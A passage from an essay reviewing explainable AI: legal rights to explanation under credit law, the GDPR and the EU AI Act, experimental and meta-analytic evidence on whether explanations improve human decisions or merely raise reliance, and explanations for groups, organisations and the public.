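Questionnaires about satisfaction or trust are even easier to run, because they have no correct answers. Participants using Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, for example, rate whether an explanation has sufficient detail and lets them judge when to trust the system. Their weakness is that people can feel they understand a model when they don't, as the study by Kaufman and colleagues showed.

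Studying individuals also takes fewer participants to reach a given statistical precision. If half of 100 independent participants give a certain answer, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the same people form 20 committees of five, and each committee gives one answer, the standard error is √(0.25 / 20), or about 11 points. To match the precision of the first study, the researcher would need 100 committees, or 500 people, and would have to schedule each committee's members to meet at the same time.

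Researchers do care about the time and expense of evaluation. Hoffman and colleagues want methods that are quick and easy to score, and *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) warns that measures involving people can be expensive and hard to reproduce. But these sources compare fast measures with slow ones, or people with formulas. They don't compare individuals with groups. The three levels don't exclude groups either, since a loan committee could take part in an application-grounded test.

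Researchers who run experiments tend to recruit individuals, probably because it costs less. But the large majority of papers in the count by Nauta and colleagues had no user study, and cost can't explain why such papers also appeal to "the user".

### Rights that belong to individuals

Credit law required explanations for individuals decades before explainable AI became popular. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons, not just that she missed the required score. In the loan example, the bank would have to tell the applicant with a high income and high debt that her debt was the problem. Lenders usually give at most four reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limit. A short list of factors behind one decision closely resembles LIME's output, but that doesn't show that the law inspired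 the method.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of such a decision. But recitals aren't binding, and Article 22, which is, doesn't mention explanations.

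Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation creates a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it doesn't, because legislators had dropped the right from the binding text. Others cited Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it was unclear whether this meant the logic of the system in general or of the particular decision.

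The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how a system used their data to reach a result. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

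Counterfactual explanations are the method most clearly linked to the GDPR. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had the law in mind when they proposed them in 2017. The law's effect on the rest of the field is harder to establish. Hoffman et al. and Mueller et al. both mention the right to explanation as a reason the subject matters, but both still describe the regulation as a proposal, months after it took effect in May 2018. They seem to have used it to motivate their research rather than to design it.

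Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a more explicit right. If a decision relies on certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, and significantly affects a person, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

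Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether that date still holds. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for uses such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant might argue that it already applies. A bank could reply that the right depends on rules for high-risk systems that are not yet in force.

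### Which methods could satisfy the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which methods best fit the Act. They selected ten methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and decided which properties each provision of the Act requires.

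For Article 86, an explanation should name only features that matter, miss none that do, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts half. The marks fall into three categories, and the final score is their average:

score = (faithfulness + robustness + simplicity) / 3

SHAP has marks of 5 on both faithfulness measures, 4 on both robustness measures and 3 for simplicity. Dividing by 5 gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. The next table compares SHAP with four other methods, including Anchors (if-then rules), RuleSHAP (rules selected using SHAP) and DiCE (counterfactuals). The totals for DiCE and LIME follow from the published marks and formula.

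| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME gets the lowest total of the nine methods eligible for Article 86. The tenth, the partial dependence plot, is ineligible because it doesn't explain individual decisions. SHAP also comes first for the Act's other explanation duties, with 0.84 for instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) and 0.76 for technical documentation (Article 11).

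These rankings depend on the researchers' judgement. Sovrano and colleagues took their first set of marks from ChatGPT, then changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They found that modest changes to the legal weights left the ranking intact, but they didn't vary the marks, which are more subjective. They also say a high score does not prove legal compliance.

More importantly, none of the seven properties measures whether an applicant understands the explanation or can use it to contest a decision. SHAP gets the top score for faithfulness, yet its values may not show the applicant that low debt alone would have been enough. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it. Analysing the model cannot reveal this, so the bank would have to describe its own organisation.

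The Act is less focused on individuals than Article 86 suggests. The documentation and instructions it requires are for authorities and for organisations that use AI systems. The right to an explanation of a decision belongs to a person, but Sovrano and colleagues note that the law doesn't always require an explanation tailored to that person. An explanation for an "average" customer or patient may be enough. Researchers therefore have a good legal reason to explain individual decisions, but a weaker one to measure success by a particular person's mental model.

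### Explanation as a conversation

The most influential argument for tailoring explanations comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the computer scientist Tim Miller. He complained that researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how humans explain things to one another, and concluded that people's explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

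A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another, so the explanation for the same score can change with the alternative it is compared to. The applicant with a high income and high debt, for example, scores 40. If she asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, the answer is her debt, but if she asks why she scored 40 instead of 10, the answer is her income.

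Explanations are selective because people pick one or two causes from many. The bank's refusal also depended on its threshold of 50 and the past loans in its training data, but an applicant would rarely expect to hear about these. Miller warns that people's choice of causes is biased, so an explanation that seems natural may leave out something important.

Explanations are social because one person gives them to another, taking into account what the other already knows. Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who treated explanation as a conversation that follows the usual rules. Speakers should say what is true and relevant, say enough but not too much, and say it clearly. Mueller and colleagues add that explaining something the listener already understands can make her think she has misunderstood it.

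Miller's account partly supports the focus on individuals, because a good explainer has to know what the listener is asking and what she already believes, and a single message for everybody can't be tailored to each person. Gunning and Aha cite his review as part of the psychological research on explanation, but DARPA had already chosen its target.

But Miller's account also undermines the usual experiments, because someone who looks at a heatmap and predicts the model's next output isn't having a conversation. She can't say which alternative she has in mind, ask a follow-up question or point out that the explanation uses a word she doesn't know. An experiment based on his account would let her do these things and would cover the whole exchange, which would make it slower to run and harder to score.

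Conversation is even harder with several listeners. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, while a regulator may want to know why it approves more men than women. Her debt is a good answer to the applicant's question but a poor answer to the regulator's. Miller's review is mainly about one party explaining something to another, so it offers little guidance on which question to answer when both will read the same document.

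## Whether explanations help individual users

Researchers usually hope that an explanation will help a user predict a model's outputs, understand how the model works, and trust it when it deserves trust, but they rarely test whether it does. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Ashley Suh and colleagues collected 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. They found terms suggesting an evaluation with people in 253 papers and confirmed a human study in 128 of those, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

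The share that Suh and colleagues found is far below the 22% that Nauta and colleagues reported, probably because Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method at large AI conferences, while Suh and colleagues counted any paper that matched their keywords. Some of the 18,254 papers may also have run tests with people without using the terms that Suh and colleagues looked for. The exact share is uncertain, but by either count most papers offer no evidence that their explanations help anyone.

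### Predicting a model's outputs

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran one of the more careful tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. About thirty students with some training in computer science or statistics worked with models that either classified film reviews as positive or negative or used census data to predict whether a person had a high income. The students predicted a model's outputs, studied examples with explanations, and then predicted again.

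Hase and Bansal left explanations out of the final forward simulation test because an explanation often reveals the output it explains. They also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so that a student could not score well by judging the film review herself and assuming the model agreed.

Of the five methods tested, LIME raised students' accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points. A method that showed a similar case from the training data helped students predict how a changed input would affect the output. Most other combinations of method and task had no clear benefit. LIME may have done better on the census data because the same few features appear in every case, so students can apply what they learn from one case to the next, while the words in film reviews vary much more. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

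In preregistered experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested readable models with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions.

People who saw the formula of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, possibly because they had too much information to take in. This fits poorly with Rudin's argument that readable models make mistakes easier to find, although she was mainly thinking of developers and other professionals, and these participants were members of the public.

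Newer tests involve language models. In 2025, Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues studied whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answer to a slightly different request. The explanations helped with news summaries but needed much more improvement for medical suggestions, where a wrong prediction could do more harm.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Some studies of comprehension rely on people's own reports of how well they understand. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a survey in which people who found their AI system more explainable also said they understood it better. The associations were small. Perceived explainability, perceived transparency and knowledge of AI together accounted for 38% of the variation in reported understanding. The survey didn't test whether their understanding was correct,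 and people who like a system may rate it highly on every question.

In their study of loan models, Kaufman and colleagues found only a modest correlation between reported and actual understanding, so reported understanding is a limited guide to actual understanding.

Even professionals misread explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used two common tools. One was the SHAP package, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted typical faults in the data, such as missing ages replaced by the average age, to see whether the tools would help people find them.

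Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some explained away suspicious results by inventing a plausible story about the data. These mistakes can also affect loan applicants and regulators, who often depend on a data scientist to choose an explanation and pass it on. If the data scientist misreads the chart, they will get a wrong account even when the explanation method is faithful.

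Letting people ask questions might correct such misunderstandings, as Miller's account of explanation suggests. In *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), people who tried a simulated loan system liked explanations they could query, but the study had only seven participants, all from the author's neighbourhood and circle of friends. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) provides better evidence by comparing a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. Better understanding and higher trust partly explained why people relied on the system too much. People who trusted the system more were more likely to follow it, and less likely to stick to their own correct answer when the system was wrong.

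### Why more trust is no success in itself

A user relies on a model appropriately if she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she follows 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so she makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions. Now suppose that explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation:

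| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 80 |

Her accuracy has risen although she has become no better at telling good advice from bad. She would have done equally well by following every recommendation without reading anything. In general, if a model is right with probability *p* and explanations raise acceptance of all its advice by Δ, accuracy changes by

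Δ × (2p − 1)

Following a model more often improves decisions if the model is right more than half the time. An experiment can therefore report better decisions when people have only become more willing to follow the model. If the same people later used a model that was right 40% of the time, this habit would make their decisions worse.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this kind of indiscriminate trust in 2021. Their participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

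Explanations written by language models seem to have a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how persuasive these explanations were. The explanations did not meaningfully improve participants' accuracy or their ability to judge how likely they were to be right. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, which could matter in an emergency.

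People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, according to an experiment cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). When the model was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose the explanation users preferred would have picked the wrong one for those cases.

Too little trust causes errors as well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) repeatedly asked people how much they trusted an AI assistant and compared their answers with what they did next. The more people trusted the assistant, the more often they followed wrong advice (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across the tasks) and the less often they rejected right advice (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations compare groups of decisions at each level of trust, which averages out much of the variation between individuals, so they overstate how well trust predicts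 any one person's behaviour. Still, they show why designers can't just aim for the highest possible trust.

Explanations are not especially effective at raising trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The abstract calls this correlation moderate, but it is weak by the scale used in the text. The results also differed widely across studies. More importantly, the analysis doesn't separate deserved from undeserved trust, so it can't show whether a stronger correlation would have been better.

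### Pooled effects on decisions

Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) is the largest recent meta-analysis of how explanations affect decisions. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions with a right and a wrong answer. It excludes studies that asked participants to predict the model's output, so its results concern how well people do their own task.

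He made two comparisons, one with people who had no help and one with people who saw the AI's advice but no explanation. Only the second isolates the effect of explaining. The effects are in Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples:

| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
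| Same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.09 is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person with plain advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations did nothing. Even 0.09 may be an overestimate, because the weakest studies reported the largest gains. When Haag removed studies with a high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

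The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with advice alone, feature scores had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be somewhat helpful or harmful. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether counterfactuals serve their main purpose. A counterfactual that shows a refused applicant how to get a loan has succeeded even if it would not help a loan officer classify her.

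A harder test is whether a person and a model together outperform the better of the two alone, which *Explain To Decide* calls complementary team performance. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (a pooled effect of −0.23), and explanations did not change this.

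The two meta-analyses are compatible. Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time on her own and a model is right 80% of the time. With the model's advice she reaches 76%, and with explanations added, 77%. Explained advice then beats no help by seven points and plain advice by one, but the bank would still make fewer errors if it used the model alone. It might have legal or moral reasons to keep her involved.

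### Evidence from clinicians

Members of the public have little experience with most of these tasks, so experts might use explanations better. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals assess or treat patients. Clinicians viewed the systems with explanations positively in 20 studies, neutrally in 11 and negatively in none.

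This tally measures clinicians' opinions of the systems. It is encouraging about acceptance, but clinicians can like a system that doesn't improve their decisions. The largest study had 116 participants and tested Grad-CAM heatmaps for diagnosing melanoma. The heatmaps increased dermatologists' confidence and trust without significantly improving their accuracy. In a cardiology study, LIME likewise made clinicians more confident but didn't change their decisions. In a neurology study, clinicians performed worse the more explainable they found the system.

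Most of the studies were also small. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had at least 30. A study of 16 clinicians can show that a heatmap is confusing, but it is unlikely to detect an effect as small as the one Haag found.

Some studies reported better decisions. In one, doctors used a system that predicted complications after surgery and showed the three features that contributed most to each prediction. Their risk assessments improved by 12% for one complication and 16% for another, compared with assessments made without the system. But the doctors received the predictions as well as the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed little.

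*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a benefit in 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. In one, similar examples raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the clinicians also saw the AI's diagnosis, so the explanation may not account for the whole gain. Counting positive studies also gives a trial of ten clinicians the same weight as a trial of a hundred.

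A better design varies whether the advice is correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a clinician study that did this. Clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than those who weren't. This shows over-reliance isn't inevitable, but the review also found it in some studies, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

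### Language models as raters

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method. They prompted the model to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and how well the explanation would help someone calibrate their trust.

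The language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. This is fairly strong evidence that a language model can predict which explanations people will rate highly, and a developer could use such a model to remove confusing charts before a user study. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues say the ratings are not a direct substitute for human assessments.

Human ratings are a poor measure of whether explanations help. The students in Hase and Bansal's study could not tell which explanations had improved their predictions, so a language model that perfectly imitated their ratings would repeat their errors. To find out whether explanations help a loan officer reject more bad advice, researchers have to observe her decisions.

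The set-up also limits what can be learned about the explanations from the ratings. The prompt names the method, so the language model may partly be repeating text about SHAP from its training data. It gets the prediction and some of the input values but can't query the model being explained, so it can't directly check whether an explanation is faithful and could give a high mark to a false one that looks reasonable. It also still has its knowledge of statistics when told to answer as an end user, whereas a real applicant may never have seen a feature score.

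### Whether the experiments are to blame

Defenders of explanations can reply that the experiments used the wrong tasks, interfaces or methods, which is plausible in some cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies by estimating how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the participants' own judgements, and how much better with the explanations as well. In one study, about whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew, so even an ideal decision-maker would barely have improved. In the other, about deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions.

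Poor results on the first task therefore don't show that people are bad at using explanations. Researchers could avoid such tasks by first testing participants without explanations, then choosing explanations that give them information they lack. But this also narrows the claim that explanations help users, since an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model may be useless to someone who already knows everything in it.

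The type of explanation may matter more than Haag's averages suggest. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they guessed incomes from tables and occupations from short biographies. With feature scores, people decided no better than they did unaided and relied more on the AI's wrong predictions. Showing them two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each, reduced over-reliance and helped people and AI together outperform either alone.

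The loan example suggests why. A feature score shows the officer that the model gave high income a lot of weight. To reject the model's advice, she must already know that income deserves less weight for this applicant. If she instead sees two similar past applicants whom the model approved and who didn't repay, she has a reason to doubt the advice even without a theory about income.

The study was small, however, and 73% of participants either used AI tools often or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which examples were worse than feature scores at producing appropriate reliance. The earlier study used a different kind of example, so "example-based explanations" may be too broad a category to recommend or reject.

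Interfaces can also discourage people from checking explanations. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. Other researchers slowed people down or made them think before accepting advice, which reduced over-reliance but made the system less pleasant to use. A company that wants satisfied customers may therefore have little incentive to choose the interface that produces the best decisions. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which covers 20 papers on explanations, reports that showing several explanations at once increased mental effort and that explanations sometimes slowed people down.

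The most promising version of the reply is that study participants had too little practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. In a typical study, people completed about 30 trials in one session, with no practice beforehand. They weren't told which answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn when to distrust the model. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions.

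When people got explanations but no feedback, person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31. When people got both, the effect was +0.30, but its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern fits the idea that explanations can help people recognise a model's mistakes once they have seen enough of them.

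But this evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. A radiology study in the clinical survey supports the idea that explanations affect learning. Explanations helped radiologists learn more from an accurate system and draw fewer false lessons from a poor one.

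Some jobs offer this kind of practice. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days. But a loan officer may wait years to find out whether an approved applicant repays, and usually never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

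## Explanations for groups, organisations and the public

Even an explanation that works perfectly for one person can leave out something important about a model. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts, North and South, apply to the bank for a loan:

| Applicants | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt (approved) | 60 | 30 |
| High income, high debt | 20 | 50 |
| Low income, low debt | 10 | 10 |
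| Low income, high debt | 10 | 10 |

The bank sends every refused applicant a true explanation. An applicant with a high income and high debt learns that she would have got the loan if her debt had been low. She would get the same letter in either district, because the model doesn't use district as an input. She can act on the letter or contest it, but she can't learn from it that the bank approves 60% of applicants in North and 30% in South.

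Pooling all the refusal letters wouldn't solve this. The refused applicants would count 40 refusals in North and 70 in South, but they still wouldn't know how many people had applied. If 700 people had applied in South, 70 refusals would mean an approval rate of 90%.

The gap between the districts, like the one between men and women, depends on who applies, so the model's decision rule doesn't reveal it. Data on the applicants shows that each district has 80 with a high income, but 20 of these have high debt in North and 50 in South, which accounts for the entire difference. A refused applicant has little use for this information, but a local council deciding whether to pay for debt advice would want it.

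### Groups that decide together

A council also differs from an applicant because its members have to reach a decision together. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied how people without technical knowledge of AI use explanations in groups and alone. The 43 participants, in eight focus groups and twelve individual interviews, all considered whether Austria's public employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company developed the algorithm for the agency, which never used it in practice and put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections.

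The explanations were 36 printed sheets, each answering one question about the data, the system's workings, its use by job counsellors, or its political and institutional context. Participants started with four sheets and could ask for the rest. They answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could appeal against a decision, and then decided whether the agency should deploy the system.

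People working alone did better on the questions about Harald, getting about 3.2 out of four right on average, compared with about 2.2 for members of groups. Many of them calculated Harald's chance of employment exactly, while every group that tackled this question estimated or guessed. However, the individuals had 20 minutes and the groups had 15, and all but one of the individuals had been to university. Education probably isn't the whole reason, since a group of mostly university-educated participants also failed to do the calculation.

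The groups benefited in ways the four questions didn't measure. Members divided up the reading, corrected each other and left the arithmetic to whoever was good at it. In one group, a member who had supported the system read the sheets on its weights and objected that it favoured men and took care duties into account only for women. Three of the group's four members changed their votes from yes to no. Another group noticed that the system gave a 30% chance of employment to a graduate looking for work in IT and a 52% chance to a cleaner with only compulsory schooling. People in the individual interviews often said they missed this kind of exchange.

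Discussion could also make decisions worse. In a group of retired volunteers, three people who had opposed the system ended up supporting it, and one of them admitted to switching for the sake of agreement without having changed their mind. The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble with the sheets, and some members gave up on them. This is a serious problem for public deliberation, because job-seekers are the people the system would have scored.

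All participants received explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of the sheets from the effect of talking. The sheets were also very different from the output of a typical explanation method. Context was the only category that participants requested in every session, and they couldn't have learned who was responsible for the model or why the agency wanted it from any analysis of the model itself.

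In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, asking 93 individuals and 92 groups of online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Everyone saw the predictions of COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used by courts, but, as far as the study's design shows, no explanations. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

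Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and sometimes used its prediction to settle a disagreement. They were no more accurate, and their members understood no better which features mattered to its predictions. The lack of a gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because COMPAS was right in only 56.7% of the cases from which the researchers drew the test. A group that followed it 10 percentage points more often, regardless of whether it was right, would gain only about 1.3 points in accuracy. However, groups were more confident when they correctly overruled the program, and their accuracy differed less between black and white defendants.

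### What changes when several people share an explanation

*XAI for Group-AI Interaction* (Naiseh, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes four difficulties in designing explanations for groups. The paper presents no data of its own, but the two experiments illustrate most of its points.

Explaining AI to a group is difficult partly because its members differ in knowledge, influence and attitudes to AI. An explanation that suits a data scientist may exclude a colleague who has never seen a feature score, and simplifying it may remove what the data scientist needs. Schmude and colleagues had this problem when they put approximate weights on the basic sheets and exact ones on the more detailed sheets. One group couldn't work out why the weights differed.

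Groups can also amplify biases. Members may suppress their doubts to preserve harmony, as some of the retired volunteers did, or give every opinion equal weight when one member knows far more than the rest. A shared explanation can also mislead every member at once. If three loan officers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If all three believe the same misleading chart, they make the same mistake, and the vote has no advantage over a single officer.

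Having somebody argue the other side could counter a premature consensus. Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave this role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*. This wouldn't correct a false explanation unless the devil's advocate had access to better evidence.

An explanation can also affect group members' trust in each other, not just in the model. If a chart contradicts an experienced loan officer, her colleagues may start to doubt her, even when the chart is wrong. Naiseh and colleagues suggest that groups agree in advance on how to interpret explanations and resolve such conflicts.

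The last difficulty is evaluation. The usual measures of satisfaction and comprehension apply to one person at a time, so they do not show whether the best-informed member persuaded the others or whether the group agreed for good reasons. The retired volunteers' unanimous decision would have counted as a success on a test that rewarded consensus.

### Explanations inside organisations

Members of an organisation often use a model at different times and without meeting. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) argues that these users need to know how their colleagues have dealt with the model's advice. Its example is a salesperson offering cloud software to a large financial company. An AI tool recommends a price and explains how it arrived at that figure. She follows the recommendation, but the client chooses a competitor. The technical explanation may have been correct,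 but the model didn't take into account the client's budget or other circumstances that had led her colleagues to depart from its advice.

Ehsan and colleagues propose showing such information alongside the recommendation, which they call social transparency. The display tells the user what earlier users did with the model's advice, why they did it, who they were and when it happened. At the bank, a loan officer reviewing a refusal might see the following:

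| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Overruled the model and approved the loan |
| Why | The applicant had repaid a debt that was still on her record |
| Who | A senior loan officer at the same branch |
| When | Three weeks ago |

SHAP could show the officer that debt counted against her applicant, but only the colleague's note would prompt her to check whether the debt still exists. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that social transparency requires no change to the model and works even if the model is a black box.

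The evidence for its benefits is preliminary. Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people who used or worked on AI systems and showed them an imagined interface. The interviews suggest that such a display could help people decide when to trust a model and when to act together, but they don't show that anyone made better decisions with it. A record of past decisions can also spread mistakes if the senior officer was wrong and others copy her because of her rank. Employees who know that colleagues will read their reasons may write down the safest reason instead of the real one.

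Social transparency shares past experience with one user at a time. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), several people produce the explanation. Herrmann draws on two earlier investigations of predictive maintenance, which uses software to detect signs that a machine is about to fail. In the more relevant one, a manufacturer monitors the pumps it has installed for its customers. A machine-learning system flags unusual sensor readings, which may be harmless.

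The company's data analysts can work out which combination of readings triggered an alert. Its service technicians, sometimes with help from the engineers who develop the pumps, can judge whether that combination indicates a fault or a rare but normal state. Neither group can fully explain the alert alone. Herrmann concludes that explaining AI "turns out to be teamwork", and that managers have to set aside working time for it.

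Once the team understands an alert, it can add a rule to the company's conventional monitoring software. When the same pattern recurs, the software can display the rule that triggered the warning, so colleagues on another shift can read part of what the opaque model detected. Someone may also have to pass the explanation on to the customer, who needs to know what to do about the pump and probably doesn't care about the statistics.

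The other case, at a German car manufacturer, shows that an organisation may also need explanations of what its staff do. The system's warnings go to a plant operator, who decides whether they matter. If the operator overrides an alarm, the service team has to understand why. The managers considered letting only a few selected users adjust the system, because they feared that operators might raise the warning thresholds to avoid work. Operators objected that these users would know too little about the individual machines.

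Herrmann's 2026 chapter draws on case studies published in 2020 and 2023. The evidence, which comes from interviews and group discussions, shows how people in two companies divided up the work of understanding a model, or planned to, but not that they prevented more breakdowns than a single well-trained user would have.

### Why individual rights can neglect collective interests

Outside an organisation, people affected by a model may never meet, and the law mostly gives them individual rights to explanations. Critics object that these rights neglect shared interests. For example, every applicant could exercise her right and get a true answer without anyone learning about the difference between North and South.

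Individual rights to explanation are also hard to use. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right well. An applicant who has been refused a loan also has little reason to spend weeks investigating how the bank treats her district. Edwards and Veale put more hope in measures that apply to a system as a whole, such as impact assessments and certification.

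In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argues that information about one person helps organisations make decisions about others who resemble her, so individual control over data can't represent everyone with a stake in its use. The argument also applies to explanations. A past borrower's records affect future applicants through the bank's training data, but the bank may never make another decision about her, so she would have no refusal to ask about. The future applicants would have no say over how the bank uses her records.

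The public may also need an explanation before a system has made decisions about individuals. Austria's employment agency never used its algorithm on a real job-seeker, so nobody had a decision to contest. People could still reasonably ask what the system was for, which features it used and whether the agency should have it. Schmude and colleagues adopt the view that AI in public institutions is a matter of public interest, and that an institution must therefore be able to justify such a system and open it to validation and public debate.

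Despite this criticism, individual rights are still useful because people can organise around them. In 2023, for example, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with Uber and Ola drivers who had used their data-protection rights, with a union's support, to demand information about automated decisions. But this required a union and years of litigation, and people who don't know they belong to a disadvantaged group are unlikely to organise.

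### Methods that explain more than one case

Some explanation methods already describe a subgroup or a whole population. The simplest produce cohort explanations. REPID, which Julia Herbinger, Bernd Bischl and Giuseppe Casalicchio presented in 2022, splits the data so that the ICE lines within each part have similar shapes, then draws a partial dependence plot for each part.

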